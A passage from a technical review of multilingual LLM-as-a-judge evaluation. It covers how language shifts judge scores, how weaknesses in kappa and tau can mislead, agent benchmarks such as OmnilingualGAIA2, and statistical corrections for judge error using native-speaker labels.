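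When all the answers are correct, kappa mostly measures whether a judge's mistakes fall on the same items in every language. If the mistakes are rare and scattered, kappa is close to zero. Adding wrong answers to the test fixes this. If GPT-3.5 had also graded an equal number of wrong answers just as well, it would have accepted half of all the answers. Chance agreement would then be 50%, actual agreement would still be 96.1%, and kappa would be 0.92.

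The low average therefore doesn't show that judges are inconsistent in general, though some clearly were. On translation, for example, Llama rejected almost half of the correct answers.

Fu and Liu also found that larger models and multilingual training didn't reliably improve consistency. Consistency didn't rise steadily with size from the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5, and on translation the 14B version was more consistent than the 72B one. On yes-or-no verdicts, the multilingual Aya had an average consistency of 0.27, the same as Qwen2.5 72B and below GPT-4o's 0.34.

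The problem with kappa affects these comparisons too, because a larger model that accepts more of the correct answers can get a lower kappa. Comparing Aya with models that differ in many other ways is also a weak test of multilingual training. The result on size has some independent support. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found that model size poorly predicted how well they performed across languages.

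Fu and Liu suggest a majority vote among three open judges to make verdicts more consistent. In their results, the vote usually had a higher kappa than the worst judge, but it beat the best judge in only two of ten comparisons.

### When system rankings change between languages

Rank correlation can be misleading for a different reason. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with the same mix of industries, customer problems and dialogue lengths in each language. GPT-5-mini then graded 100 dialogues per model in each language for grammar, readability, fluency and coherence.

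The researchers compared the rankings of the six models using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means a complete reversal. For grammar, tau was between 0.84 and 0.93. For coherence, it was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that the judge can't assess coherence consistently across these languages.

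The coherence scores in the same paper give a different picture. The scale runs from 0 to 3.

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

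The rankings are almost the same in all three languages, and tau calculated from these averages is 0.83 to 0.87. Only two pairs of neighbouring models change places or tie, and the top pair never differs by more than 0.02.

The paper's appendix also contradicts its main text, giving a tau of +0.28 for Finnish and Hungarian with no reversed pairs. A tau that low without reversals would require many ties, which are likely when scores are close to the maximum. The estimates are also very uncertain. For Estonian and Finnish, the appendix gives −0.38, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to +0.65. The evidence that coherence rankings broke down is therefore weak.

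Even a real change in ranking wouldn't prove that the judge caused it, because the models wrote new dialogues in each language and the judge was therefore scoring different texts. Llama 3.1 8B may have scored 2.34 in Estonian and 2.62 in Finnish because its Estonian dialogues made less sense. Three native speakers read 100 of the Estonian dialogues and found some in which the customer's name changed or the customer returned goods that had not yet arrived. Nobody checked whether such faults were equally common in Finnish and Hungarian.

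Chung and Freienthal argue that content quality was comparable because a measure of semantic similarity was stable across languages. But that measure compares a model's dialogues with others in the same language, so it can't establish whether the model's Estonian dialogues are as good as its Finnish ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't completely rule out real differences in coherence.

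They also tried to rule out other causes. They report that using an Estonian version of the judge's prompt changed the average score on each criterion by less than 0.05, but the coherence scores of the two weakest models fell by 0.10 and 0.11. In another check, they compared six judges and found similar results, but this tested how well the judges identified details such as the industry and the customer's problem, not how they graded coherence.

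Having the judge grade faithful translations of the same dialogues would separate the two explanations. If the rankings still changed more than they do between identical runs, the cause would be the judge or the translations, and native speakers could check the translations.

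## How large the effects are beside real quality differences

Changing the language of a response can shift a judge's average score by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. That is larger than most gaps between neighbouring systems on one judge-graded leaderboard, and it can make a real drop in quality between languages look like a gain. The effect is much smaller when the judge decides only part of the result. In a 2026 test of AI agents where programs make most of the checks, the effect lowered the pass rate in Hindi by about 2 percentage points, while every agent's average drop outside English was at least 7.7 points.

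### Gaps between competing systems

In the test of Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian dialogues by Chung and Freienthal, GPT-5-mini also graded the six systems for fluency, on a scale from 0 to 3. The Finnish averages were 2.56, 2.45, 2.22, 1.82, 1.81 and 1.13. Across the three languages, the 15 gaps between adjacent systems in the rankings have a median of 0.23, and only three are wider than 0.40. In each language, the best and worst systems are 1.3 to 1.5 points apart. A leaderboard would show these gaps, but they also come from a judge's scores and may not match the true differences in quality.

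AI agents also score close together in the middle of the ranking. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on tasks such as managing email and calendars. On average across ten languages other than English, the best agent scored 15.1 points above the second, and the worst scored 12.0 points below the sixth. The other four gaps between neighbours ranged from 0.8 to 4.3 points.

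### Gaps between languages without a judge

A test with an answer key can measure how much worse a system does in another language without using a judge. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives Claude models' scores on a translated multiple-choice exam as percentages of their English scores. For four models, the figures range from 96.6% to 99.4% in Hindi and from 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba. For older models, an earlier version of the page gave figures of 92.4% to 96.8% in Hindi and 52.7% to 80.3% in Yoruba.

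The best of these models therefore loses less than 1% of its English score in Hindi. As real gaps shrink, a judge needs to be more accurate to detect them. An offset that was small compared with the old Yoruba gap could be larger than a new gap.

Models probably lose more performance outside English on other work than on a multiple-choice exam. In Caciolai and colleagues' test, all seven agents, including a Claude model, solved a share of tasks at least 8.8 percentage points lower outside English than in English.

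### Rewording an English prompt

Translating a prompt also changes its wording, so it helps to know how much rewording alone changes a judge's verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this in English with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw every item under two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study also repeated prompts unchanged. The drop in agreement due to rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings.

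Rewording the grading prompt lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on whether a statement was true, 4.5 on which of two chatbot responses was better, and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant. When judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, agreement fell by 18.1 points. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one point. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the drop to 7.4 points.

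Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both JudgeSense and Judge-LS. In Judge-LS, translating pairs of responses into Chinese changed 14.2% of its choices. In JudgeSense, rewording the instruction changed 10.4% of its choices between chatbot responses, and repeating the same instruction changed 3.5%. The two tests used different items, and Judge-LS translated the responses as well, so the difference between the translation and rewording figures doesn't isolate the effect of language. But two differently worded English prompts could produce a large part of the flip rate seen between languages.

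Nobody independently checked that each pair of instructions in JudgeSense asks for exactly the same judgement. The JudgeSense results also don't show whether rewording raises or lowers the average score.

### The yardsticks together

Only figures in the same unit are directly comparable.

| Unit | What differs | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a 1-to-5 scale | Language of the same responses, average of four judges | 0.4 to 0.5 | Zhou and colleagues |
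| Points on a 1-to-5 scale | Language of the same responses, two newer judges | 0.55 to 1.28 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Points on a 0-to-3 scale | Neighbouring systems, fluency | Median 0.23 | Chung and Freienthal |
| Percentage points of tasks solved | Neighbouring agents, outside English | 0.8 to 15.1 | Caciolai and colleagues |
| Percentage points of tasks solved | English and other languages, same agent | 8.8 to 18.4 | Caciolai and colleagues |
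| Percentage of the English exam score | English and Hindi, same model | 0.6 to 3.4 | Anthropic |
| Percentage points of agreement | Wording of an English prompt, two possible answers | 3.4 to 5.7 | Bellibatlu and colleagues |
| Percentage points of agreement | Wording of an English prompt, ratings from 1 to 5 | 18.1 | Bellibatlu and colleagues |

Dividing each difference by the length of its rating scale allows a rough comparison. The language shift of 0.45 covers 11% of a 1-to-5 scale, and the gap of 0.23 between neighbouring systems covers 8% of a 0-to-3 scale. The two are therefore about the same size, though judges may use the scales differently.

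The choice of judge can affect scores more than the language does. In the data from Mehrabi and colleagues, the judge accounts for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the language for 4.3%.

### An offset of 0.45 in practice

Suppose a system deserves an average of 4.0 in English and 3.7 in Hindi, and the judge adds 0.45 to its Hindi scores. The Hindi average becomes 4.15, so a real drop of 0.30 looks like a gain of 0.15. Any offset above 0.30 would make the system appear better in Hindi than in English. Testing more responses wouldn't help, because the offset doesn't average out.

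Now suppose a rival deserves 3.5 in Hindi. With the same offset, it scores 3.95 and still trails by 0.20. It can overtake only if an interaction raises its score by more than 0.20 relative to the other's.

In Zhou and colleagues' centred scores, 18.8% of the variance came from interactions, in which particular responses gained or lost in particular languages. These changes mostly average out over many responses. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interaction has a standard deviation of √0.188 × 0.8 = 0.35 for a single response. Over 500 unrelated responses, the standard error of the average is 0.016.

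The interaction becomes a problem when many of one system's responses share a feature that the judge reacts to. Zhou and colleagues compared translations of the same responses rather than competing systems, so they didn't measure this. Chung and Freienthal did compare systems, but they couldn't separate the judge's errors from real changes in quality.

### Human and model rankings in ten Indian languages

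An older study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), shows how well a judge's rankings can match those of native speakers. It tested 30 models, with 12 to 20 in each of ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language on health, finance and local culture. Three people and GPT-4 compared pairs of responses and also graded responses individually for language quality, task quality and made-up content.

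| Agreement | Pairwise comparison | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, single items (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Between people and GPT-4, single items (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Between human and GPT-4 leaderboards (Kendall's tau) | 0.76 | 0.65 |

When GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, it agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but it agreed much less well when it graded responses directly. Its leaderboards matched people's better than one would expect from the individual verdicts, because many errors cancel out when a system is graded on many items. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.76 means that the two leaderboards rank 12% of the pairs of systems in the opposite order, and 0.65 means 17.5%. For direct grading in Bengali, tau was only 0.43, which means more than a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order.

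Some errors don't cancel out. GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did. When people found made-up content in both responses, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, while people did so in 53%. Its direct grades agreed less with people's on cultural questions (0.24) than on the others (0.37).

The study had no English comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from language. GPT-4 might also have favoured itself in English. The judge is now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date. Pairwise comparison may still have its advantage, but that needs testing on current judges.

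### An agent test that limits the judge's role

OmnilingualGAIA2 is a translation of GAIA2, an English test in which an agent uses the apps on a simulated phone. A task might be to find some flats, save them and email a broker. Each task comes with the actions a correct solution requires, and a verifier compares these with what the agent did. Programs check countable details, such as the number of actions and the guests at a calendar event, and a judge checks free text, such as an email's content.

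Caciolai and colleagues translated the tasks into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. The model Gemma 4 31B did this in three steps:

1. It translated the text on each simulated phone, one app at a time.
2. It made a table of names and phrases that appear in more than one place, with a fixed translation for each.
3. It used the table to translate the user's request and the expected actions, and a final pass replaced leftover English.

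The table matters because a task can become impossible if the request and the calendar give the same event different titles. Identifiers and timestamps stayed the same. The team tried having a second model review the translations, but it changed fewer than 9% of the fields, mostly for style, and the review made no measurable difference. Gemma, which did the translation, was also one of the agents tested, so the team repeated the translation with a Qwen model. Neither agent did noticeably better on its own family's translations.

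The judge's prompt for checking content contained only English examples, so a correct message in another language could fail. The team removed the examples and rewrote the checks to suit any language. They call this localising the prompts, but it differs from translating a rubric into each language.

They then compared two judge models, each with the original and the localised prompts, on agent recordings that people had already marked as pass or fail. The table shows agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa. The last column covers only recordings whose verdict depended on the judge.

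| Judge | Prompts | All 414 recordings | 153 that depended on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Localised | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Original | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Localised | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The differences between the four versions are too small to be meaningful. All these recordings were in English, where localising the prompts shouldn't matter much. The team tested only the last version on translated recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that localising helped in other languages, as it was meant to.

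On the 153 translated recordings, that version's agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in Chinese. The judge was most lenient in English, where it passed 102 recordings, and strictest in Hindi, where it passed 95. It passed between 96 and 101 in the other languages, and people had passed 100. In Zhou and colleagues' test, judges scored Hindi higher than English, so a difference between languages measured on open-ended ratings may not apply when judges check against an expected answer.

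The seven passes lost in Hindi are 4.6% of the recordings that depended on the judge, but 1.9% of all 369 recordings in the translated set. A program decided the verdicts for the recordings that did not depend on the judge, and those verdicts were the same in every language. This estimate assumes that the translations were faithful enough for the English human verdicts to remain correct.

### The language gap that remained

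The next table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
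| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

For three agents, Caciolai and colleagues also recorded the first check that each unsuccessful attempt failed. This table shows how many percentage points higher the failure rate was in other languages than in English.

| Type of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 17.0 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| Wrong number of actions (program) | 10.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
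| Text rejected (judge) | 6.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Only about a third of each rise came from the judge's checks. Even if all of Claude's additional text rejections were mistakes, its failure rate still rose by at least 10.8 points.

An AI system sorted Claude's failures by cause, and five people who reviewed 140 of its labels agreed with 128 of them. The team estimates that 55% of the gap came from the agent's own errors, 35% from faulty translations and 10% from the verifier. Claude's gap in single attempts was 14.0 points, so the verifier accounted for about 1.4 points, close to the 1.9 points from the Hindi recordings.

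One task asked for events whose titles began with "Research". In Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, "titles" was translated as "job titles", and the agent found nothing. Another task asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when there were two. In English, the singular prompted Claude to ask which one. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark whether a noun is singular or plural, and in those languages Claude deleted both contacts. The judge also made mistakes. It failed one Spanish attempt for misspelling "Dupont", which the agent had spelled correctly.

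The 55% figure for agent errors is probably too high. An agent that leaves a guest off a calendar event, then deletes the event and recreates it correctly, fails for taking too many actions. The team counted such cases as agent errors, but the linguists who examined them considered many of them grading faults.

### Controls for a capability comparison

A comparison of capability across languages can divide the grading in the same way. Programs can check dates, amounts, recipients and the final state of a calendar or file, so the judge grades only the free text. The evaluator should report how many verdicts depend on the judge and measure its accuracy on those alone. Otherwise, high overall agreement could come mostly from items that programs decided.

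Program checks are more consistent across languages than a judge, but they aren't always more accurate. On all 414 English recordings, the GAIA2 verifier's pass rate was 10 to 11 percentage points below the human pass rate. On the 153 that depended on the judge, the two rates nearly matched, so the programs caused most of the extra strictness. A program can also treat languages differently, for example by rejecting the German "1.250,50" because it was written for the format "1,250.50".

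The evaluator can also calculate a worst case, as in the calculation for Claude, by counting every extra text rejection in languages other than English as a pass. If a clear gap remains, the judge's strictness can't explain it. The judge could also hide a gap by being too lenient in some languages, so the evaluator should check a sample of the text the judge accepted.

Translated tasks need their own check, because a faulty translation can make a task impossible. If any agent solves a task in Hindi, the Hindi version is solvable. Someone should inspect the tasks that no agent solves, because dropping them automatically would also remove real failures. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that faulty translations made 6.4% of their combinations of task and language impossible for Claude.

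The gap between languages depends more here on the number of attempts and how many must succeed than on the judge. Claude's gap between English and other languages was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, 14.0 in single attempts and 17.5 when all three had to succeed. Evaluators should choose the success criterion in advance and use it for every language.

These controls don't help much with essays or conversations, because the free text itself is being tested, so it is best to compare those within one language.

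### Claims that survive effects of this size

The claim that agents do worse outside English still holds, because the drop is several times the judge's measured effect. Claude Opus 4.7's 15-point lead over the next agent also holds. Kimi's 0.8-point lead over Gemini is too small to rely on. The paper's text puts Kimi behind Gemini outside English, but its table puts Kimi slightly ahead.

In Chung and Freienthal's test, the fluency gap between the best and worst systems is large enough that a half-point shift in scores would not reverse their order. If the judge's error differs between systems, a shift of that size could reverse the order of many systems ranked next to each other.

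A judge's average scores alone are not enough to establish that a system is equally good in two languages, because an offset of 0.45 could hide a real drop of the same size. Exams scored with an answer key avoid this problem, but their results can still be affected by faulty translations.

Few of these measurements cover the strongest current judges. Even the newest judges in Zhou and colleagues' test were small models. OmnilingualGAIA2 tested large commercial models as agents but used an open model as the judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* says studies of multilingual judging commonly rely on a single judge, which makes it hard to tell whether a result would hold for another model.

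JudgeSense includes some stronger models. It has none from OpenAI and tests only English. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating in 92% of exact repeats but only 74% of reworded prompts, so a capable model can still be sensitive to wording. Newer models weren't consistently more stable. The newest Gemini model was the most stable of the 16 judges with reliable results on all four tasks, while Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable.

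## Correcting scores with native-speaker labels

Native speakers can usually grade only a small share of the responses in an evaluation. Evaluators can compare those grades with the judge's and use the difference to correct the judge's results on the rest. The right correction depends on whether the evaluator needs comparable scores, a rate or an average, and on how they chose the responses for native speakers to grade. With a few hundred labels per language, a corrected rate can still be off by several percentage points.

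### Subtracting an offset

The simplest correction removes the average effect of language from every score. The evaluator grades parallel items in each language and calculates:

offset = judge's average in that language − judge's average over all languages

corrected score = raw score − offset

Changing the cutoff has the same effect as changing the scores. If the Hindi offset is 0.4 and the general cutoff is 3.5, the evaluator can subtract 0.4 from every Hindi score or raise the Hindi cutoff to 3.9. Per-language cutoffs require identifying the language of each response, which is unreliable for mixed-language text.

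Native speakers should check the parallel items first, and a chatbot's own answers can't replace those items. If the chatbot really writes worse Hindi than English, an offset measured on its answers would include that difference in quality, and subtracting the offset would hide the problem the evaluation was meant to find.

Zhou and colleagues tested this correction on the four reward models in their 23-language experiment. The table shows how the correction changed the acceptance gap between languages, in percentage points.

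| Category | Gap before | Gap after | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 | 55.2% |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 | 66.9% |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 | 56.9% |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 | 64.8% |
| All | 33.4 | 11.6 | 60.9% |

Subtracting each language's average score always makes the averages equal, whatever caused the differences. The paper also reports that the correction removed 100% of the variation between these averages, and presents this as confirmation that one number per language captures the shift, but the result doesn't test that claim. The acceptance gap is a better test, though an easy one, because the team calculated the offsets from the same scores that it then corrected. The remaining gap would probably be larger on new responses.

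The cutoff was also at the median, where differences in spread matter least. After correction, the standard deviation was 5.92 for English scores and 4.69 for Persian scores. If both are normally distributed around the same mean, half of the responses in each language would pass a cutoff at the mean. At a cutoff 10 points higher, 4.6% of English responses and 1.7% of Persian responses would pass.

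When scores spread unequally across languages, an evaluator can set a separate cutoff for each language so that the same share of parallel items passes. Different items would still pass in different languages, because no single offset removes the interaction between language and item. That interaction accounts for an average of 18.8% of the variance across reward models, with a range of 10.8% to 25.3%.

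Zhou and colleagues didn't test the correction on AI judges, and it works less well for judges when responses must score above a cutoff. If a judge gives only whole marks, cutoffs of 3.5 and 3.9 accept the same responses, because both accept only 4s and 5s. The correction works better for a judge's average scores, as long as the offset is about the same for good and bad responses.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

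Many evaluations report a rate, such as the share of harmful responses. A judge lowers the reported rate when it misses harmful responses and raises it when it flags harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it does not flag.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's English responses and 10% of its Swahili responses are harmful. The judge's specificity is 0.97 in both languages, but its sensitivity is 0.95 in English and 0.70 in Swahili.

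| Per 1,000 responses | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Harmless but flagged | 27 | 27 |
| All flagged | 122 | 97 |
| Observed harmful rate | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The chatbot looks safer in Swahili only because the judge misses more there. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

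true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English, this gives (0.122 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.092 / 0.92 = 10%. For Swahili, it gives (0.097 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.067 / 0.67 = 10%.

Each language needs its own error rates. If the evaluator used the English sensitivity for Swahili, the corrected rate would be 0.067 / 0.92 = 7.3%, and Swahili would still look safer.

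The denominator measures how informative the judge's verdicts are. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge's error rates are the same in two languages, the observed gap between them is the true gap multiplied by the denominator, just as a weak judge shrinks the lead in a pairwise comparison.

Yeom and colleagues checked their judge, M-Prometheus 14B, on multiple-choice answers with short explanations. In a sample of answers, the judge accepted 66.0% and human reviewers accepted 37.9%. With the judge's labels, accuracy would have been 3.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. The gap was 19.8 points when they matched the chosen option to the answer key instead.

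The judge's specificity was 0.53, and its acceptance rate implies a sensitivity of about 0.96, so the correction's denominator is about 0.49. If the judge's error rates had been the same in both languages, the gap would have roughly halved. Instead, it shrank by four fifths, which suggests that the judge was also more lenient on Hindi questions. The comparison is rough because the reviewers also rejected correct options with wrong explanations. The team dropped the judge for this test and used the answer key, which is better than any correction when a key exists.

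### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of labels, and errors in them carry over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/h₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/h₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n responses, t is the corrected rate, h₀ is the number of labelled harmless responses and h₁ is the number of labelled harmful ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable.

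With 100 labelled harmful responses, the Swahili sensitivity of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.09. If the specificity and the observed rate were known exactly, the corrected rate would be 10%, plus or minus 1.3 points in Swahili and 0.5 points in English. But the evaluator also has to measure specificity, which matters more here because nine in ten responses are harmless. The next table gives the margin of error when the judge has graded enough responses to make the observed rate practically exact.

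| Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | English margin | Swahili margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±3.3 points | ±4.7 points |
| 100 | 300 | ±1.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±1.1 points | ±2.0 points |

With 100 harmful and 300 harmless labels in each language, the corrected gap between English and Swahili is zero, plus or minus 3.5 points. The correction removed a false difference of 2.5 points, but the evaluation still can't rule out a real difference of 3 points.

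Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing labels between the two types:

harmless labels / harmful labels = (1/observed rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In the Swahili example, this ratio is 2.9, or about 290 harmless responses for every 100 harmful ones. They suggest starting with about 10 of each type to get rough error rates. Choosing responses by type is difficult in practice because nobody knows which are harmful until they are labelled, and a random sample would need about 1,000 responses to include 100 harmful ones.

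Labelling only the responses that the judge flagged would be cheaper, but it can't measure sensitivity, because the labellers would never see the harmful responses that the judge missed. Another option is to write harmful and harmless responses and measure the judge's error rates on those. The share of harmful responses in this set can differ from the share in the real evaluation without biasing the correction, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. That assumption fails if the written examples are more blatant than real ones, because the judge will catch more of them.

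Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval on simulated data with 1,000 graded responses and 200 labels. Intervals calculated from the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals also had good coverage, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar systems.

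The same method works for a rating scale if the evaluator replaces the two error rates with a table showing how often each true score receives each judge score. A five-point scale needs 20 such rates per language. Most evaluators won't have enough labels for that and would do better to reduce the scale to pass or fail.

### Prediction-powered inference

For an average score, the evaluator can correct the judge's mean directly, without modelling its errors. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

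corrected mean = judge's mean on all items + average of (human score − judge score) on a labelled sample

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 Swahili responses an average score of 3.85. The judge and native speakers then both grade another 200 responses, chosen at random from the same source. The judge's average for these is 3.80 and the native speakers' is 3.52, which is 0.28 lower. The corrected mean for the 2,000 responses is therefore 3.85 − 0.28 = 3.57.

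If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is √(0.8²/200 + 0.9²/2,000) = 0.06. The 95% interval is therefore about 3.45 to 3.69. Using only the 200 human grades, with a standard deviation of 1.1, would give a margin of 0.15 instead of 0.12. Adding the judge's scores narrows the interval about as much as adding 135 human grades would.

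A tuned version puts a weight on the judge's contribution:

corrected mean = human mean on the sample + weight × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The evaluator estimates the weight that minimises the variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the labelled items are a random sample, the basic method has a lower variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction. With 1,000 random labels per language and far more responses graded by the judge, the paper's formulas give these 95% margins for the harmful-response example.

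| Method | English margin | Swahili margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±1.2 points | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 points | ±1.5 points |
| Tuned version | ±1.0 points | ±1.4 points |

In Swahili, correcting the judge's rate for its errors gives a slightly less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which their correction can be more precise than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

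The tuned method saves more human labels when the judge's scores correlate more strongly with the human ones. With many judge scores available, it reduces the variance by a fraction that is at most the square of the correlation. Mehrabi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.46 for African-language translations. If ordinary correlations are similar, 100 human labels combined with judge scores would be only about as precise as 105 to 127 human labels alone. When the correlation is below 0.5 and human and judge scores are equally spread out, the basic method is less precise than human labels alone, so the weight matters most in the languages that judges handle badly.

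Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues recommend different methods because they make different assumptions about the labelled responses. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the responses under evaluation. Suppose the evaluator instead uses a purpose-built Swahili set in which half of the responses are harmful. The judge flags 36.5% of that set, 13.5 points below the human rate. Prediction-powered inference would add those 13.5 points to the observed 9.7% and give 23.2%, more than twice the true rate of 10%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 10%. An evaluator would therefore use prediction-powered inference with a random sample and the sensitivity and specificity correction with a purpose-built set.

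### Dividing labels among languages

The best way to divide labels among languages depends on the question. Estimating an average over all users requires most of the labels to be in the languages people use most, while comparing languages requires enough labels in each one, including rarely used ones.

Suppose an evaluator has 800 labels to measure the gap between English and Swahili. The differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 in English and 1.0 in Swahili, and 90% of users write in English.

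| Division of labels | English | Swahili | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of users | 720 | 80 | ±0.22 |
| Equal | 400 | 400 | ±0.11 |
| By standard deviation | 300 | 500 | ±0.11 |

Allocating labels in proportion to standard deviation is the most precise method in theory, but here it is barely better than an equal split, which doesn't require estimating the standard deviations in advance.

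Within each language, the evaluator can use the judge's scores to choose which responses to label. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, show that dividing the data into suitable groups before sampling can make the intervals substantially narrower. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend an even simpler procedure as a starting point:

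1. Group the responses by judge score.
2. Label the same fraction of each group, chosen at random.
3. Average the human scores in each group.
4. Combine these averages, weighting each by the size of its group.

This estimate uses only human scores, so the judge affects which responses people read but not the grades. In their main tests, the researchers divided the responses into ten score groups and labelled a quarter of all items. Adding the best fixed linear correction then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. A correction reduced the error more when there were fewer groups.

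Liu and colleagues found that labeling fewer of the responses that the judge scores with confidence sometimes helped a lot, but could increase the error when human scores varied widely among those responses. This is a particular risk in languages that the judge handles poorly, since Prometheus 2 gave confident but unfounded reasons for its scores in Amharic and Malayalam.

Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they used a first batch of labels to decide where to collect the rest. A cautious version of this method reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight set-ups based on human preferences. For the question-answering systems, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Lower error for individual systems didn't always make it easier to identify the best one. The data were grouped by task or opponent rather than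 language, so these results are only a guide to correcting scores across languages.

### When native speakers disagree

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but fluent readers often disagree with each other. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that, in every language tested, people agreed with a trained judge on whether answers were truthful about as well as they agreed with each other, although agreement between people was measured on only 50 items. When the two levels of agreement are this close, correcting the judge towards one person's labels may replace the judge's errors with that person's.

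Labelling errors matter most when the outcome is rare. Suppose the Swahili labellers get 5% of harmful and 5% of harmless responses wrong. In a set of 1,000 responses, they label 95 of the 100 harmful ones as harmful, along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. They therefore label 140 responses, or 14%, as harmful, when the true rate is 10%. The judge's measured sensitivity falls from 0.70 to about 0.48, because it doesn't flag most of the 45 mislabelled harmless responses. Putting the measured error rates into the formula gives the labellers' rate of 14%. If the English labellers made no mistakes, the corrected results would show a 4-point gap between the two languages even if the responses in both were equally safe.

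Groups of raters can also use the same scale differently. If Hindi speakers are more reluctant than English speakers to give a 5, the correction lowers the Hindi scores even if the responses are equally good. Yeom and colleagues had only one reviewer for each response language, so there is no way to tell how much of the 14-point gap in Hindi came from a strict judge and how much from a lenient reviewer.

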